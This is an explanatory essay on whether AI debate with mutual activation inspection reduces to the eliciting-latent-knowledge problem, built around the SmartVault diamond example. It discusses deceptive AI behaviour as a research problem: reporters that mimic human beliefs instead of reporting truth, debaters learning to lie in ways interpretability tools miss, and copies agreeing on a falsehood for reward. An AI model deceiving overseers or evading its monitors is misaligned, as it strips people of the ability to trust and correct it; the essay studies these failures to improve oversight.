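# Whether AI debate with internal inspection reduces to the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

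## Debate, internal inspection and the question of reduction

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a human, and each earns reward when the judge sides with it. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to produce its outputs but does not state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of training a system to report what an AI model knows when people cannot check the report and when reporting what people would believe scores just as well in training.

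One proposal is to let each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. A debater with this access might catch a lie that no amount of questioning would reveal. The worry is that someone must still work out what the activations mean, which is the ELK problem again. Opinions differ even on whether debate without inspection can elicit latent knowledge. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, states that debate "should, in theory, elicit latent knowledge". The researchers who posed ELK concluded that debate does not solve the problem, even on generous assumptions about how well debate works.

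### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the basic rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so raising one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. Debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. When human time is limited, a model that predicts human verdicts can replace the human judge. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

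Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step, the judge may change sides because of a fact they had not considered. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything worth knowing about either place. If both play well, an answer that survives that line would probably survive the others too, because a good opponent would have chosen the line most likely to defeat it.

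The same paper gives a more exact example of the mechanism, in which a judge who can only test single numbers wants to know how many primes lie below 2ⁿ. Testing every number would take around 2ⁿ steps. In a debate, one debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one half has a false count, and her opponent Bob points it out. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about n rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests it. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players and a judge limited to polynomial time, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller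 class. Irving and colleagues offer this result only as an analogy, since no real system plays perfectly.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter. The claim holds in the prime-counting game because a false total must contain a false part that Bob can find, and because the judge can check the last step without trusting anyone. If the judge could not check that step, the game would fail. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A judge who cannot read activations likewise cannot check what a debater's network represents, so the debaters cannot usefully argue about that either.

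In the "AI Safety via Debate" experiment, the judge was a small network that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image. Each debater committed to a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time; with six pixels chosen in debate, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results are encouraging for cases where debaters can only select evidence, but the experiment did not test what happens when a debater can misdescribe it.

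Debate has since become a standard part of plans for overseeing strong AI systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind counts "amplified oversight", which includes debate, among its main defences against misaligned models. The record so far is mixed. A survey passage in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that judges gained little once experimenters removed that difference, and that extra rounds of argument added nothing. Under the formal standard in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a debate protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering debater to the correct answer on almost all questions. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own.) The UK AI Security Institute's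 *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists other things debate would need, including good human input and a remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Irving and colleagues want the debaters evenly matched, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and the easy way to match them is to use two copies of one network. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) derives a formula under which such copies gain nothing from debating. Young represents each model's knowledge as a subspace, a set of directions in which it can represent answers. If K is the best score the stronger model can reach alone, and η measures the relevant knowledge that only the other model has, then the gain from debate is √(K² + η²) − K. With K at 0.8, the gain is about 0.006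 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. For identical models, η is zero, so there is no gain. But the score in this model depends only on the output, and there is no judge to deceive, so the result is about pooling knowledge and leaves open whether two copies can keep each other honest. Young relates the result to eliciting knowledge across models that each know something the other doesn't, whereas in ELK as first posed, it is a human who lacks the knowledge.

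### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced ELK. Its running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record next. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage would rate well.

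Footage of a safe diamond looks the same as footage of a good fake, or footage from a camera with a picture of the diamond taped over its lens. A search for plans that produce good-looking footage therefore does not favour protecting the diamond over fooling the camera, and a strong enough search may find camera-fooling plans that no human could recognise from the action sequence. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors as the vault's own planner found ways to fool them.

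If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief tampers with it, its computation must account for the tampering somewhere. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

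To train the reporter, people need cases with known answers. They can get these by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that they can see from the video whatever happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering. They hope that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will still do so when a strong AI runs the vault and the video is misleading.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

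To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which, and reasoning means inferring the probable values of the unseen nodes from the seen ones. The two nets need not contain the same nodes. The human's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

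The desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's own values into the human's terms. It searches the points in space for the one with the diamond and sets the human's node accordingly. The worry is getting the human simulator instead, which takes only the action sequence and the recorded and predicted video from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, describes a similar worry, that people do not know how to translate directly and that a search for just any mapping between the two nets may find the simulator instead.

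| Case | Where the diamond is | What a human would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful night | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Clumsy theft in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a faked picture | Gone | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

Only the first two rows supply training data. Let t(x) be the true answer in case x and h(x) the human's conclusion. The translator outputs t(x), at least wherever the predictor has the facts right, and the simulator outputs h(x). People choose training cases where t(x) = h(x), so the two reporters give the same answers and incur the same loss, the penalty for error that training tries to reduce. The data therefore favours neither reporter. Adding the third row would favour the simulator, because a human would label it "in the vault" and the translator would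 be penalised for its correct answer. Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour the simulator, since it reproduces them and the translator does not.

A preference for simple models may not break the tie in the translator's favor. The simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs rules for converting the predictor's concepts into the human's. But the simulator's size depends on the human's net and does not increase as the predictor grows. The translator's rules may get longer with every layer between the two sets of concepts, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler.

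Researchers call this gap between the two sets of concepts ontology mismatch. ARC describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The standard example is a model that represents the world as atoms where people think in objects, but Christiano and colleagues are more worried about messy mismatches, where parts of a network's reasoning correspond to no concept a human would recognise. In 2021 they thought large language models might already do some of their reasoning this way.

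"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets a strict standard for a solution. The modified system must take about as many resources to train and run as the original and do its original job about as well. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A training method fails if it would produce the wrong reporter in even one plausible world, however unlikely that world is. The standard applies only to straightforward questions of fact about which the model could hardly be confused, and it excludes borderline cases.

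### Reading an opponent

A debater lies when it makes a statement that contradicts what it believes. To prove that a debater lied about the diamond, its opponent has to establish what the debater's computation represents about the diamond, which is the same question a reporter is meant to answer.

Debate with internal inspection does not fit the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem perfectly, though. Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about the outside world, not about whether a model is lying or what it is trying to do. Their model predicts camera footage and gains nothing from being believed, whereas a debater is rewarded for being believed. The debater's network may therefore represent both facts about the vault and estimates of what the judge will believe. An inspector might conceivably learn to detect signs that an argument was composed to deceive without being able to extract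 any facts about the diamond. Only experiments can settle whether such signs exist and are reliable.

The form of access the inspector gets also matters. The most basic is raw read access, in which the debater receives its opponent's activations as additional input, with no guide to what they mean. Irving and colleagues suggested sharing activations in this way, and expected it to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater may be able to discover a lie without being able to prove it to the judge. If the debaters are copies of one network, they presumably represent the world alike, and training might teach one to use the other's activations. The judge lacks this shared background and gets only a claim in words about what the activations mean.

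A designer could go further and supply tools that locate features, which are patterns in the activations that go with some property of the input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as a compromised camera, from activations alone. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations to see how behaviour changes. These tools give the judge evidence besides the debaters' claims, but researchers label a feature based on the examples they used to find it. If humans could see the tampering in every example, a probe for "a human would notice tampering" would fit the examples as well as a probe for tampering. According to *Research agenda interpretive debate*, two independent implementations of the same steering-vector experiment might also lead to completely opposite findings, in which case each debater could cite the finding that supports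 its side.

In the arrangement most favorable to the judge, inspection provides answers in human language. The judge, or a debater acting for the judge, questions a reporter attached to the opponent's network, so the judge doesn't need to know how to interpret activations. If the reporter is a direct translator, the judge learns what the opponent knows. If it is a human simulator, the judge only hears the opinion he or she would have formed anyway, which now seems more authoritative because it appears to come from inside the network.

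These grades describe what the designers supply and don't limit what a debater can do with it. A capable debater with raw access could build its own probes or learn to translate activations into English unaided. The judge would then depend on that debater, a party to the dispute, to report the results honestly.

### Three claims in one phrase

In computer science, problem A reduces to problem B when a method for solving B can be turned into a method for solving A. Discussions of alignment use the word more loosely, and someone who says that debate with internal inspection reduces to ELK could mean any of the following:

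- (a) Inspection works only if ELK is solved.
- (b) A solution to ELK would be enough to make inspection work.
- (c) Every counterexample to proposals for ELK also defeats debate with inspection.

Claim (b) uses "reduction" in the computer scientist's sense. Given an honest reporter for any network, one could attach it to both debaters and let the judge consult it. The judge could still go wrong, because a reporter can only disclose what a model knows. If a debater puts forward an obfuscated argument in good faith, unaware of where the flaw lies, there may be no latent knowledge of the flaw to elicit. The judge may also discount an honest answer in favour of something he or she already believes.

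Suppose that debate with inspection revealed thefts from the vault that the camera never showed. The judge would then have got the truth out of a model in a case that no human could check, and this would itself solve ELK, provided the method didn't require too many resources. If claim (a) means only this, it is close to true by definition and is no objection to inspection. It is an objection only if it means that inspection cannot work until someone has first solved ELK by other means. That stronger claim can be challenged case by case. For example, an opponent's activations might lead a debater to an entry in the vault's door log that contradicts the video, and the judge could read the log without trusting anyone's account of the activations. Inspection would then have been useful even though ELK, which requires a method that works in every plausible world, remained unsolved.

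The third claim needs the most care because every counterexample in this literature applies to a particular training method. One proposal is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, because the operator knows about tricks that the observer misses. Christiano and colleagues respond with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of but misses tricks that depend on physics no human knows. Another proposal, in ARC's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible worlds that a human would consider consistent with the footage.

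Neither of these bad reporters has an opponent, but in a debate each would face a second system with access to the same activations and a reward for exposing it. The opponent could, for instance, show that the randomising reporter changes its answer about the diamond when an irrelevant number in the activations changes. That might be enough to win, in which case this counterexample does not carry over to debate. But if the judge cannot tell which numbers are irrelevant, the bad reporter may go undetected. Claim (c) therefore has to be argued one counterexample at a time. Even if it is true, it would not settle (a), because a counterexample of this kind shows only that a method can fail in some conceivable world, and the method may still catch most lies from actual models.

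## The proposal that debaters inspect each other's internals

In the simplest version of the idea, a supervisor reads a system's internals without holding a debate. Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for painting original pictures. The system copies an obscure work, and the supervisor, who has never seen it, gives the copy full marks. The system knows what it copied, but the supervisor can't tell from the picture. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the first debate paper and the report that introduced ELK, has written about this problem as "informed oversight". Roughly, a supervisor can reliably reward good behaviour only by knowing whatever the system knows about its own output.

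An obvious remedy is to show the overseer the system's thought processes as well as its output. According to *informed oversight*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the overseer could then use all the information the system has and estimate an output's value as well as the system can. But the overseer must already understand something about the system's mental architecture, because it may learn very little from access alone. Someone supervising an agent that defends a computer network could watch every bit the agent sends and still not realise that one harmless-looking sequence lets an attacker in.

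According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. Amplified oversight, which includes debate, pursues this ideal for one input and output at a time. It aims for the feedback a person would give after understanding all of the system's reasons and reflecting for as long as they liked.

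### Who reads whom

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests in one sentence that debaters could "use interpretability tools to argue that their opponent is lying or misleading the judge". These are methods for understanding a model by examining its internals. Both debaters would have the tools and use them to make arguments to the judge, but the sentence doesn't specify whether the judge would also see the tools' output.

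A fuller design, debate with transparency tools, has a model debate a copy of itself before a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of the other, and the judge sees the answers. Each can also run transparency tools on those versions and show the judge any evidence of deception or other dangerous reasoning. A debater can therefore examine its opponent as it was when it made the disputed statement, before it had heard the accusation.

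In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what an overseer would have to know. He describes a variant in which the debaters "share weights and activations with the neural net" that people want to supervise, throughout its training, instead of reading each other's internals. They then debate questions before the judge.

| Proposal | Reader | Whose internals | Means | What reaches the judge |
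|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed oversight | The overseer | The supervised system's | The overseer's own understanding | No separate judge: the overseer scores the output |
| Irving and colleagues' suggestion | A debater | Its opponent's | Raw activations | The debaters' statements |
| Debate with transparency tools | A debater | Its opponent's, including earlier versions | Transparency tools | Whatever evidence the debater presents |
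| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | A debater | Its opponent's | Interpretability tools | An argument that the opponent is lying or misleading |
| *Towards formalizing universality* | Both debaters | A third network's | Shared weights and activations | The debaters' statements |

In informed oversight, the party that reads the internals also hands out the reward. The debate versions split these two roles.

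Teaching debaters to inspect each other is itself a problem, because they have to learn how to read another network, that doing so wins debates, and which bad behaviour to look for. Practice at catching deception requires deceptive models, which designers hope never to produce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests a method for the related problem of testing AI monitors, in which developers alter real data slightly to create artificial failures and see whether the monitor flags them. Planted lies could give debaters similar practice. But a model that lies on instruction may not represent its lie in the same way as one that learned to lie because training rewarded it.

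Google DeepMind also wants tools for this purpose to be somewhat adversarially robust, so that the inspected model does not simply learn to break them. Each time a debater loses after a tool exposes its lie, training pushes it away from whatever the tool detected. The debater may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the tool misses, and the reward is the same either way. For the same reason, Google DeepMind warns that training against an interpretability method makes the method untrustworthy for later safety assurance.

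### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a speaker assures the judge that the diamond is still in the vault, and its opponent has full access to the speaker's activations.

The opponent starts by finding an internal state that matters. One method, activation patching, runs a network on two inputs that differ in a single respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In Google DeepMind's example, patching between the prompts "I hated that movie, it was" and "I loved that movie, it was" can reveal which components carry the sentiment. In the vault, the opponent could compare footage from an intact camera with footage from a camera that has a picture taped over its lens. The opponent can do this alone, and the judge could repeat the patching on trusted software. But this would only show the judge that certain activations affect the output.

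Next, the opponent works out what the state represents. A probe that predicts tampering shows that the activations correlate with a label, but not that the network uses the concept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also discusses contrast-consistent search, an attempt to do without labels. It looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves as truth should, taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. The resulting probes sometimes classified true statements correctly, but later research showed that arbitrary features can meet the same condition, and that in practice the probes picked out whatever was most salient in the data. Google DeepMind also notes the difficulty of telling a model's own knowledge from that of an entity it simulates, which in a debate would most obviously be the judge.

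The opponent may still get the meaning right, particularly if it is a copy of the speaker. It can act on its interpretation without anyone's agreement, for example by using it to choose its next question.

The inspecting debater must then infer that the speaker knows its claim is false. Even if the speaker's internal state represents the diamond being gone, the speaker might be considering this as a hypothesis or as the position it expects its opponent to defend. In some designs, the second debater has to argue for the answer it thinks less likely, so a state that represents disbelief in its own argument would show only that it is arguing the side it was assigned. Google DeepMind raises a similar difficulty about advanced chat models, which probably have many concepts about their effects on users and users' beliefs. Most of these would be harmless, and to identify the harmful ones, researchers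 may need to understand the algorithm that uses a concept as well as find the concept.

Another difficulty is that what a system "knows" depends on how one interprets it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says one could interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules, or interpret it as trying to look human and infer what it believes about people. A commenter on the post objects that in this case the interpreter is prescribing the beliefs rather than discovering them. Christiano's definition avoids choosing an interpretation by requiring an overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs found by every reasonable one. But a debater who accuses another of lying has to persuade the judge of one interpretation, and the accused debater can offer another, such as that its internal state represents what a suspicious judge would think.

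Finally, the opponent has to convince the judge. It may struggle to explain even a correct reading, since, as Google DeepMind notes, some reasoning rests on statistical patterns in large datasets or on concepts with no short description. The speaker can deny the reading, which leaves the judge with two accounts of the same activations and no independent way to choose between them. If the speaker cannot interpret its own activations well enough to respond, the judge is in effect relying on a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. In the experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

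A capable opponent can therefore carry out every step leading up to the accusation without help. But if the accusation depends on what an internal state means, or on whether it is the speaker's own belief, the judge has to trust an interpretation.

### Checkable pointers and readings offered as evidence

Inspection does not always require a trusted reporter. This report distinguishes two uses of it, a distinction not taken from the proposals themselves. A debater may read its opponent's internals and find a claim that the judge can verify without trusting the reading, which this report calls a checkable pointer. A debater may instead offer the reading itself as evidence, by claiming that an internal state has a particular meaning. The judge can accept that claim only by trusting the interpretation, so only this second use needs a trusted reporter.

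Google DeepMind's example of a legal contract, though written about ordinary debate, shows how a pointer could work. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI only has to identify a flaw in a few lines, which a person can then read. If that AI could also read the drafter's activations, it might find the lines sooner, and the judge would not need to know about the activations. In one variant in *Towards formalizing universality*, the debaters can refer to individual training examples, which a judge could also look up.

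Pointers can also come from the speaker's own statements. Under a rule called cross-examination, the opponent can erase the speaker's memory of the current context and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true. The answer carries over into the main debate, and the speaker is penalized if it contradicts itself. The opponent might use the speaker's activations to choose which proposition to ask about. The judge can then see any contradiction in the transcript without needing to know what the activations mean.

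*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a similar principle to one person questioning one model. The person accepts an answer solely because it has passed checks. The guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates must be supplied for each application. If these rates are at most 5% and 2% for a pointer to the vault's door log, the judge would accept a false claim about the log at most 7% of the time, however the debater came up with it. Such a limit is much harder to set for a reading of a debater's internals. Researchers can measure a probe's errors on questions that people can answer, but Google DeepMind says it does not know how well such probes generalise to questions too difficult for humans.

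Defeated tools also do less harm when they are used to find pointers than when their readings are used as evidence. If the speaker learns to defeat the opponent's tools, the opponent finds fewer pointers and some lies go unnoticed, but a false pointer is no more likely to survive the judge's check. A reading from a defeated tool can give the judge evidence for the wrong verdict, by making a liar look sincere or an honest debater look deceptive.

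Many real arguments would combine the two. An opponent might show that the speaker's answer about the diamond changes when someone swaps a group of activations, and then say that this group represents tampering. The judge can check that the answer changes but has to trust the opponent about what the group represents. One way to separate the parts is to delete the opponent's claims about what activations mean and see whether the remaining argument still supports the opponent's answer.

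Pointers have two limits. A debater can point to true facts that mislead, such as a log entry for a routine opening of the door, though its opponent can respond with other facts. The more serious limit is that a pointer exists only if the truth has left a trace that the judge knows how to check. If a thief fools the camera and also rewrites the door log, the opponent may have only its reading of the other debater's internals to offer. Christiano and colleagues posed ELK for such cases. Without a solution to ELK, how much inspection can help depends on how often hidden facts leave traces the judge can check.

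### Whether a copy already knows

Debaters are often copies of one network, and two copies given the same input compute the same activations, apart from any randomness. A defender of inspection may therefore argue that the opponent already knows whatever the speaker knows and needs no reporter. If the speaker received different instructions or reasoned in private, access to its activations could give the opponent the missing information. But the judge benefits only if the opponent can put what it knows into words and has a reason to.

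A debater may not be able to report what its opponent knows, even if it is a copy of that opponent. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. The model might represent her thoughts in detail and use them in its predictions without being able to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" People could get at this knowledge only indirectly, for instance by asking what Alice would say under different conditions. A second copy of the model would represent her thoughts in the same detail and be equally unable to answer.

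Christiano's work on universality helps to show why having a reason is a separate condition. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls a family of question-answering systems ascription universal if, for any computation C, the member A assigned to C is better informed than C. Christiano accepts any reasonable method for deciding what C believes. For example, if a program returns 1 for the number 113,327, and would have returned 0 had the number been composite, one may say that the program knows the number is prime. To find out what A believes, he asks it and takes its answer. He notes that this method would fail for someone who was not answering honestly.

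Christiano defines "better informed" with the condition

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

E¹ stands for A's beliefs and E² for C's, X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any suitably simple property of the two sets of beliefs. The outer E stands for the expectations of whoever is comparing them. A meets the condition if this person, after learning what A and C each believe about X, would still go by A's estimate. Suppose A puts the chance that a painting is original at 95%, while C's internal state implies 3%. If the person would side with C after learning both numbers, A does not meet the condition.

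It follows that a network can fail to be better informed than an identical copy of itself, because identical weights guarantee that both copies have the information but not that either will report it. Let A and C be the same network, and suppose its activations reveal that it copied the painting. By the generous methods that Christiano allows for C, the network knows this. But A gets credit only for its answers, so it fails the test if it answers that the painting is original.

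A universal overseer, A, would be very useful. If C proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, A would know about the backdoor. A would also provide informed oversight, because a system rewarded by A would choose the actions A rated highest, and people would have good reason to trust those ratings. In a debate between copies, though, the reward depends on the judge, who is no more likely to believe a theft occurred just because the opponent knows about it.

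When one debater says a stolen diamond is safe, an equally skilled opponent can either report the theft or agree. If the judge would side with the opponent less than half the time when it reports the theft, the opponent does better by agreeing, which gives it an even chance of winning. This holds however well the opponent understands the theft.

Christiano does not claim that shared weights would be enough. He asks separately whether debate would be universal with perfect players, and whether weight sharing or interpretability is strong enough for the players that training produces. He thinks none of his practical variants is plausibly universal without some further mechanism. In one of his hard cases, a computation simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. An overseer would have to find a "bridging hypothesis" connecting facts about atoms to facts about people. He hopes that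 finding one is not much harder than finding the simulation itself. A copy of the simulating network might already have such a connection, but the judge would still have to decide whether to believe the copy's account of it.

If a copy can point to something the judge can check, p can rise above one half without the judge having to trust either copy, and this changes the incentive. Training would then probably teach the copies to report thefts that leave a trace the judge can check. When a theft leaves no such trace, the copies would still do better by agreeing that the diamond is safe, even though both know it is gone.

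## The vault example with two opposing advocates

In the 2021 report that introduced ELK, ARC considered debate as a solution and rejected it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that someone had overcome every other objection to debate and to two related methods, iterated amplification and imitative generalization, and concluded that all three would still leave ELK unsolved. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to debate, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even under this generous assumption.

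The argument is a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world where that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either object that this world is inconsistent or propose a better method. Before debate comes up, the breaker defeats the proposal to have a trusted person label the results, because a theft may rely on physics unknown to humans.

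### Assistants that teach

The builder next proposes teaching the humans more physics. People extend their understanding of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments. ARC calls this "doing science", and AI assistants could speed it up. But a misaligned assistant might misreport its findings, so the builder needs a way to keep assistants honest. Debate and iterated amplification are two candidates. Roughly, both train AI systems only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller subtasks, until a human can judge the smallest directly.

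ARC assumes that this works, and that the assistants do as much science as their abilities and budget allow and describe the results honestly. An operator taught by them could run the vault in ways no untaught person would think of, and could label what happened. Training would then penalise a reporter that imitated an untaught person, because it would get those cases wrong.

The breaker replies that training assistants to give these lessons may take too much effort. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone could understand the adjustments. Science adds to knowledge only what people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should yield the same knowledge for the same effort. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for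 predicting protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more effort to train. Likewise, assistants able to teach people everything the vault's AI knows might take much more effort to train than the vault's AI.

ELK requires a method that adds little to the resources already needed for training. In a forum comment listed in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu suggests that training the reporter might take about a tenth of the resources used to train the predictor. With limited resources, people and their assistants can do only a limited amount of science, and training may produce a reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best understanding they could reach. That reporter would be right in every case they could label, but it would miss a theft that depended on anything beyond that understanding.

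Amplification has the same weakness. Its idealised form is HCH, in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Xu says that the main purpose of HCH is to let humans keep up with the knowledge of the systems they train, and that it fails to do this in the worst case.

ARC claims only that such a gap is plausible. A builder could win this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, about as efficiently. In 2021, ARC did not see how a builder would show this.

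### Adopting the best model directly

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn, people could apply something like it to their own beliefs. Imitative generalization is a speculative method for doing this. It considers many possible changes to a person's picture of the world and trains a model to predict what forecasts the person, with AI help, would make after adopting each one. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that the person finds improbable. One can write the score of a change z as

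score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is the probability the person gives the change beforehand. Each xᵢ is earlier footage and a sequence of actions, and yᵢ is the footage that followed. The sum is high when a person who believed z would have predicted the footage well.

Debate could serve the same purpose. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe a version in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and people test those models against the training data. They call it an unusual form of debate because a single move would be about as large as the debater's own network. A judge could still settle the debate without trusting either side, by checking which model better predicts the footage.

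ARC hopes the winning change would add facts about, say, transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" alone. People could then use the improved model to run the vault and label the results. But the search selects mainly for good forecasts, and the best forecaster may have no node for the diamond. Or it may keep a node with that name but use it for something else, which could be worse because people might not notice. Someone who adopted such a model could predict the footage very well without knowing how to tell from the model whether the diamond was in the room.

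Debate fails to solve ELK only if the predictor's knowledge is both impractical to teach and expressed in unfamiliar concepts, so the argument depends on both of the breaker's last two replies. If science could keep pace with gradient descent, honest assistants could explain the theft. If the best model still used human concepts, people could adopt it and see the theft for themselves.

### A better model and the same question

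People in that world could still examine the model they had found. Christiano and colleagues compare them to people who receive, from aliens simulating our universe, the code of the simulation and a renderer that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but with the code, people might match its parts to ordinary objects within a few years, and the right match might "click into place".

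Internal inspection would help at this stage of the argument. Debaters who read the predictor's activations are like the people with the aliens' code, and they may find the right match quickly. But ARC wants a description of how people would tell that a match is correct, for any model they might face, and not just the hope that they would recognise it. ARC would accept a procedure too slow to use, as long as a team of humans or a debate could complete it given enough time. Without such a procedure, ARC considers itself "back to square one". A human with honest assistants still has a model that forecasts well and still needs a reporter to answer questions about diamonds, and training one on the cases people can label may produce a human simulator.

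In another footnote, ARC explains how it would combine debate with ELK. The footnote is part of a proposal for guiding a powerful AI, in which a person chooses which of several possible future selves to trust with later decisions. The person might compare who they would be tomorrow if the AI locks the door with who they would be if it doesn't, and learn that the second version missed a meal. Two AI systems could debate such a choice. The debate "bottoms out" in ELK, because each debater ultimately justifies its predictions by using ELK to question the predictive model.

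In this arrangement, the advocates identify the questions that matter and the reporter answers them. The reporter's answer plays the same role as testing a single number in the prime-counting game, except that the judge can do that test unaided. If the reporter is a human simulator, even a perfectly played debate ends with the reporter repeating the judge's own mistaken belief.

### Two barristers

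Alex Ray argued for debate in a thread of short forum posts named after its first entry, *AGI will probably be deployed by a Moral Maze*. Ray imagined adding two advocates to the SmartVault, Barrister_Approve and Barrister_Disapprove, who present the human with evidence and reasoning for and against a plan. Their incentives are straightforward, and the hidden fact also seems simple, since anyone who learned that a screen was blocking the camera would change their mind at once. Ray therefore expected debate to reveal it.

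The main weakness Ray knew of was obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had described in *Debate update*. A barrister might use one to defend a bad plan, but Ray thought the human could solve this by disbelieving any argument too obscure to follow. Ray assumed Christiano had already considered all this, since he had co-written the first debate paper, and asked what the example was missing.

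Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, answered. His comment list includes all three replies that Ray received from ARC's side and shows Ray as the author of the responses to them. Xu also had first-hand experience of obfuscated arguments from taking part in many of the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran.

In his first reply, Xu said that ELK probably does concern obfuscated knowledge. The predictor's Bayes net in ARC's examples works "just because". A convincing argument that the diamond is in the room would have to show that the net explains reality well and that it implies the diamond is there. Xu did not think debate could really handle this kind of knowledge.

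Ray was puzzled because the fact about the screen is easy to understand. Xu's second reply explained the point using computational complexity. He generally counts knowledge as non-obfuscated if it lies in NP or PSPACE, the two classes that the original debate paper compared. The human's verdict may depend on a fragment of the computation small enough to examine, but the whole computation may be exponentially larger. Other fragments of the same size would lead the human to a different verdict, and no short proof shows which fragment is right. In the vault example, one advocate could show the human a few nodes that seem to place the diamond in a robber's pack, and the other could show a few that seem to place it on its pedestal.

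Ray then asked whether any fragment would do if it led the human to the right verdict. For example, if someone had put a screen in front of the camera and stolen the diamond, the system might never mention the screen but show the human something else that led them to reject the plan. Xu's third reply was that this didn't seem right, because in ELK the human asks for particular fragments and the model reports what they were "instead of inventing something else". Ray, who had thought of the system as choosing which fragments to present, accepted this.

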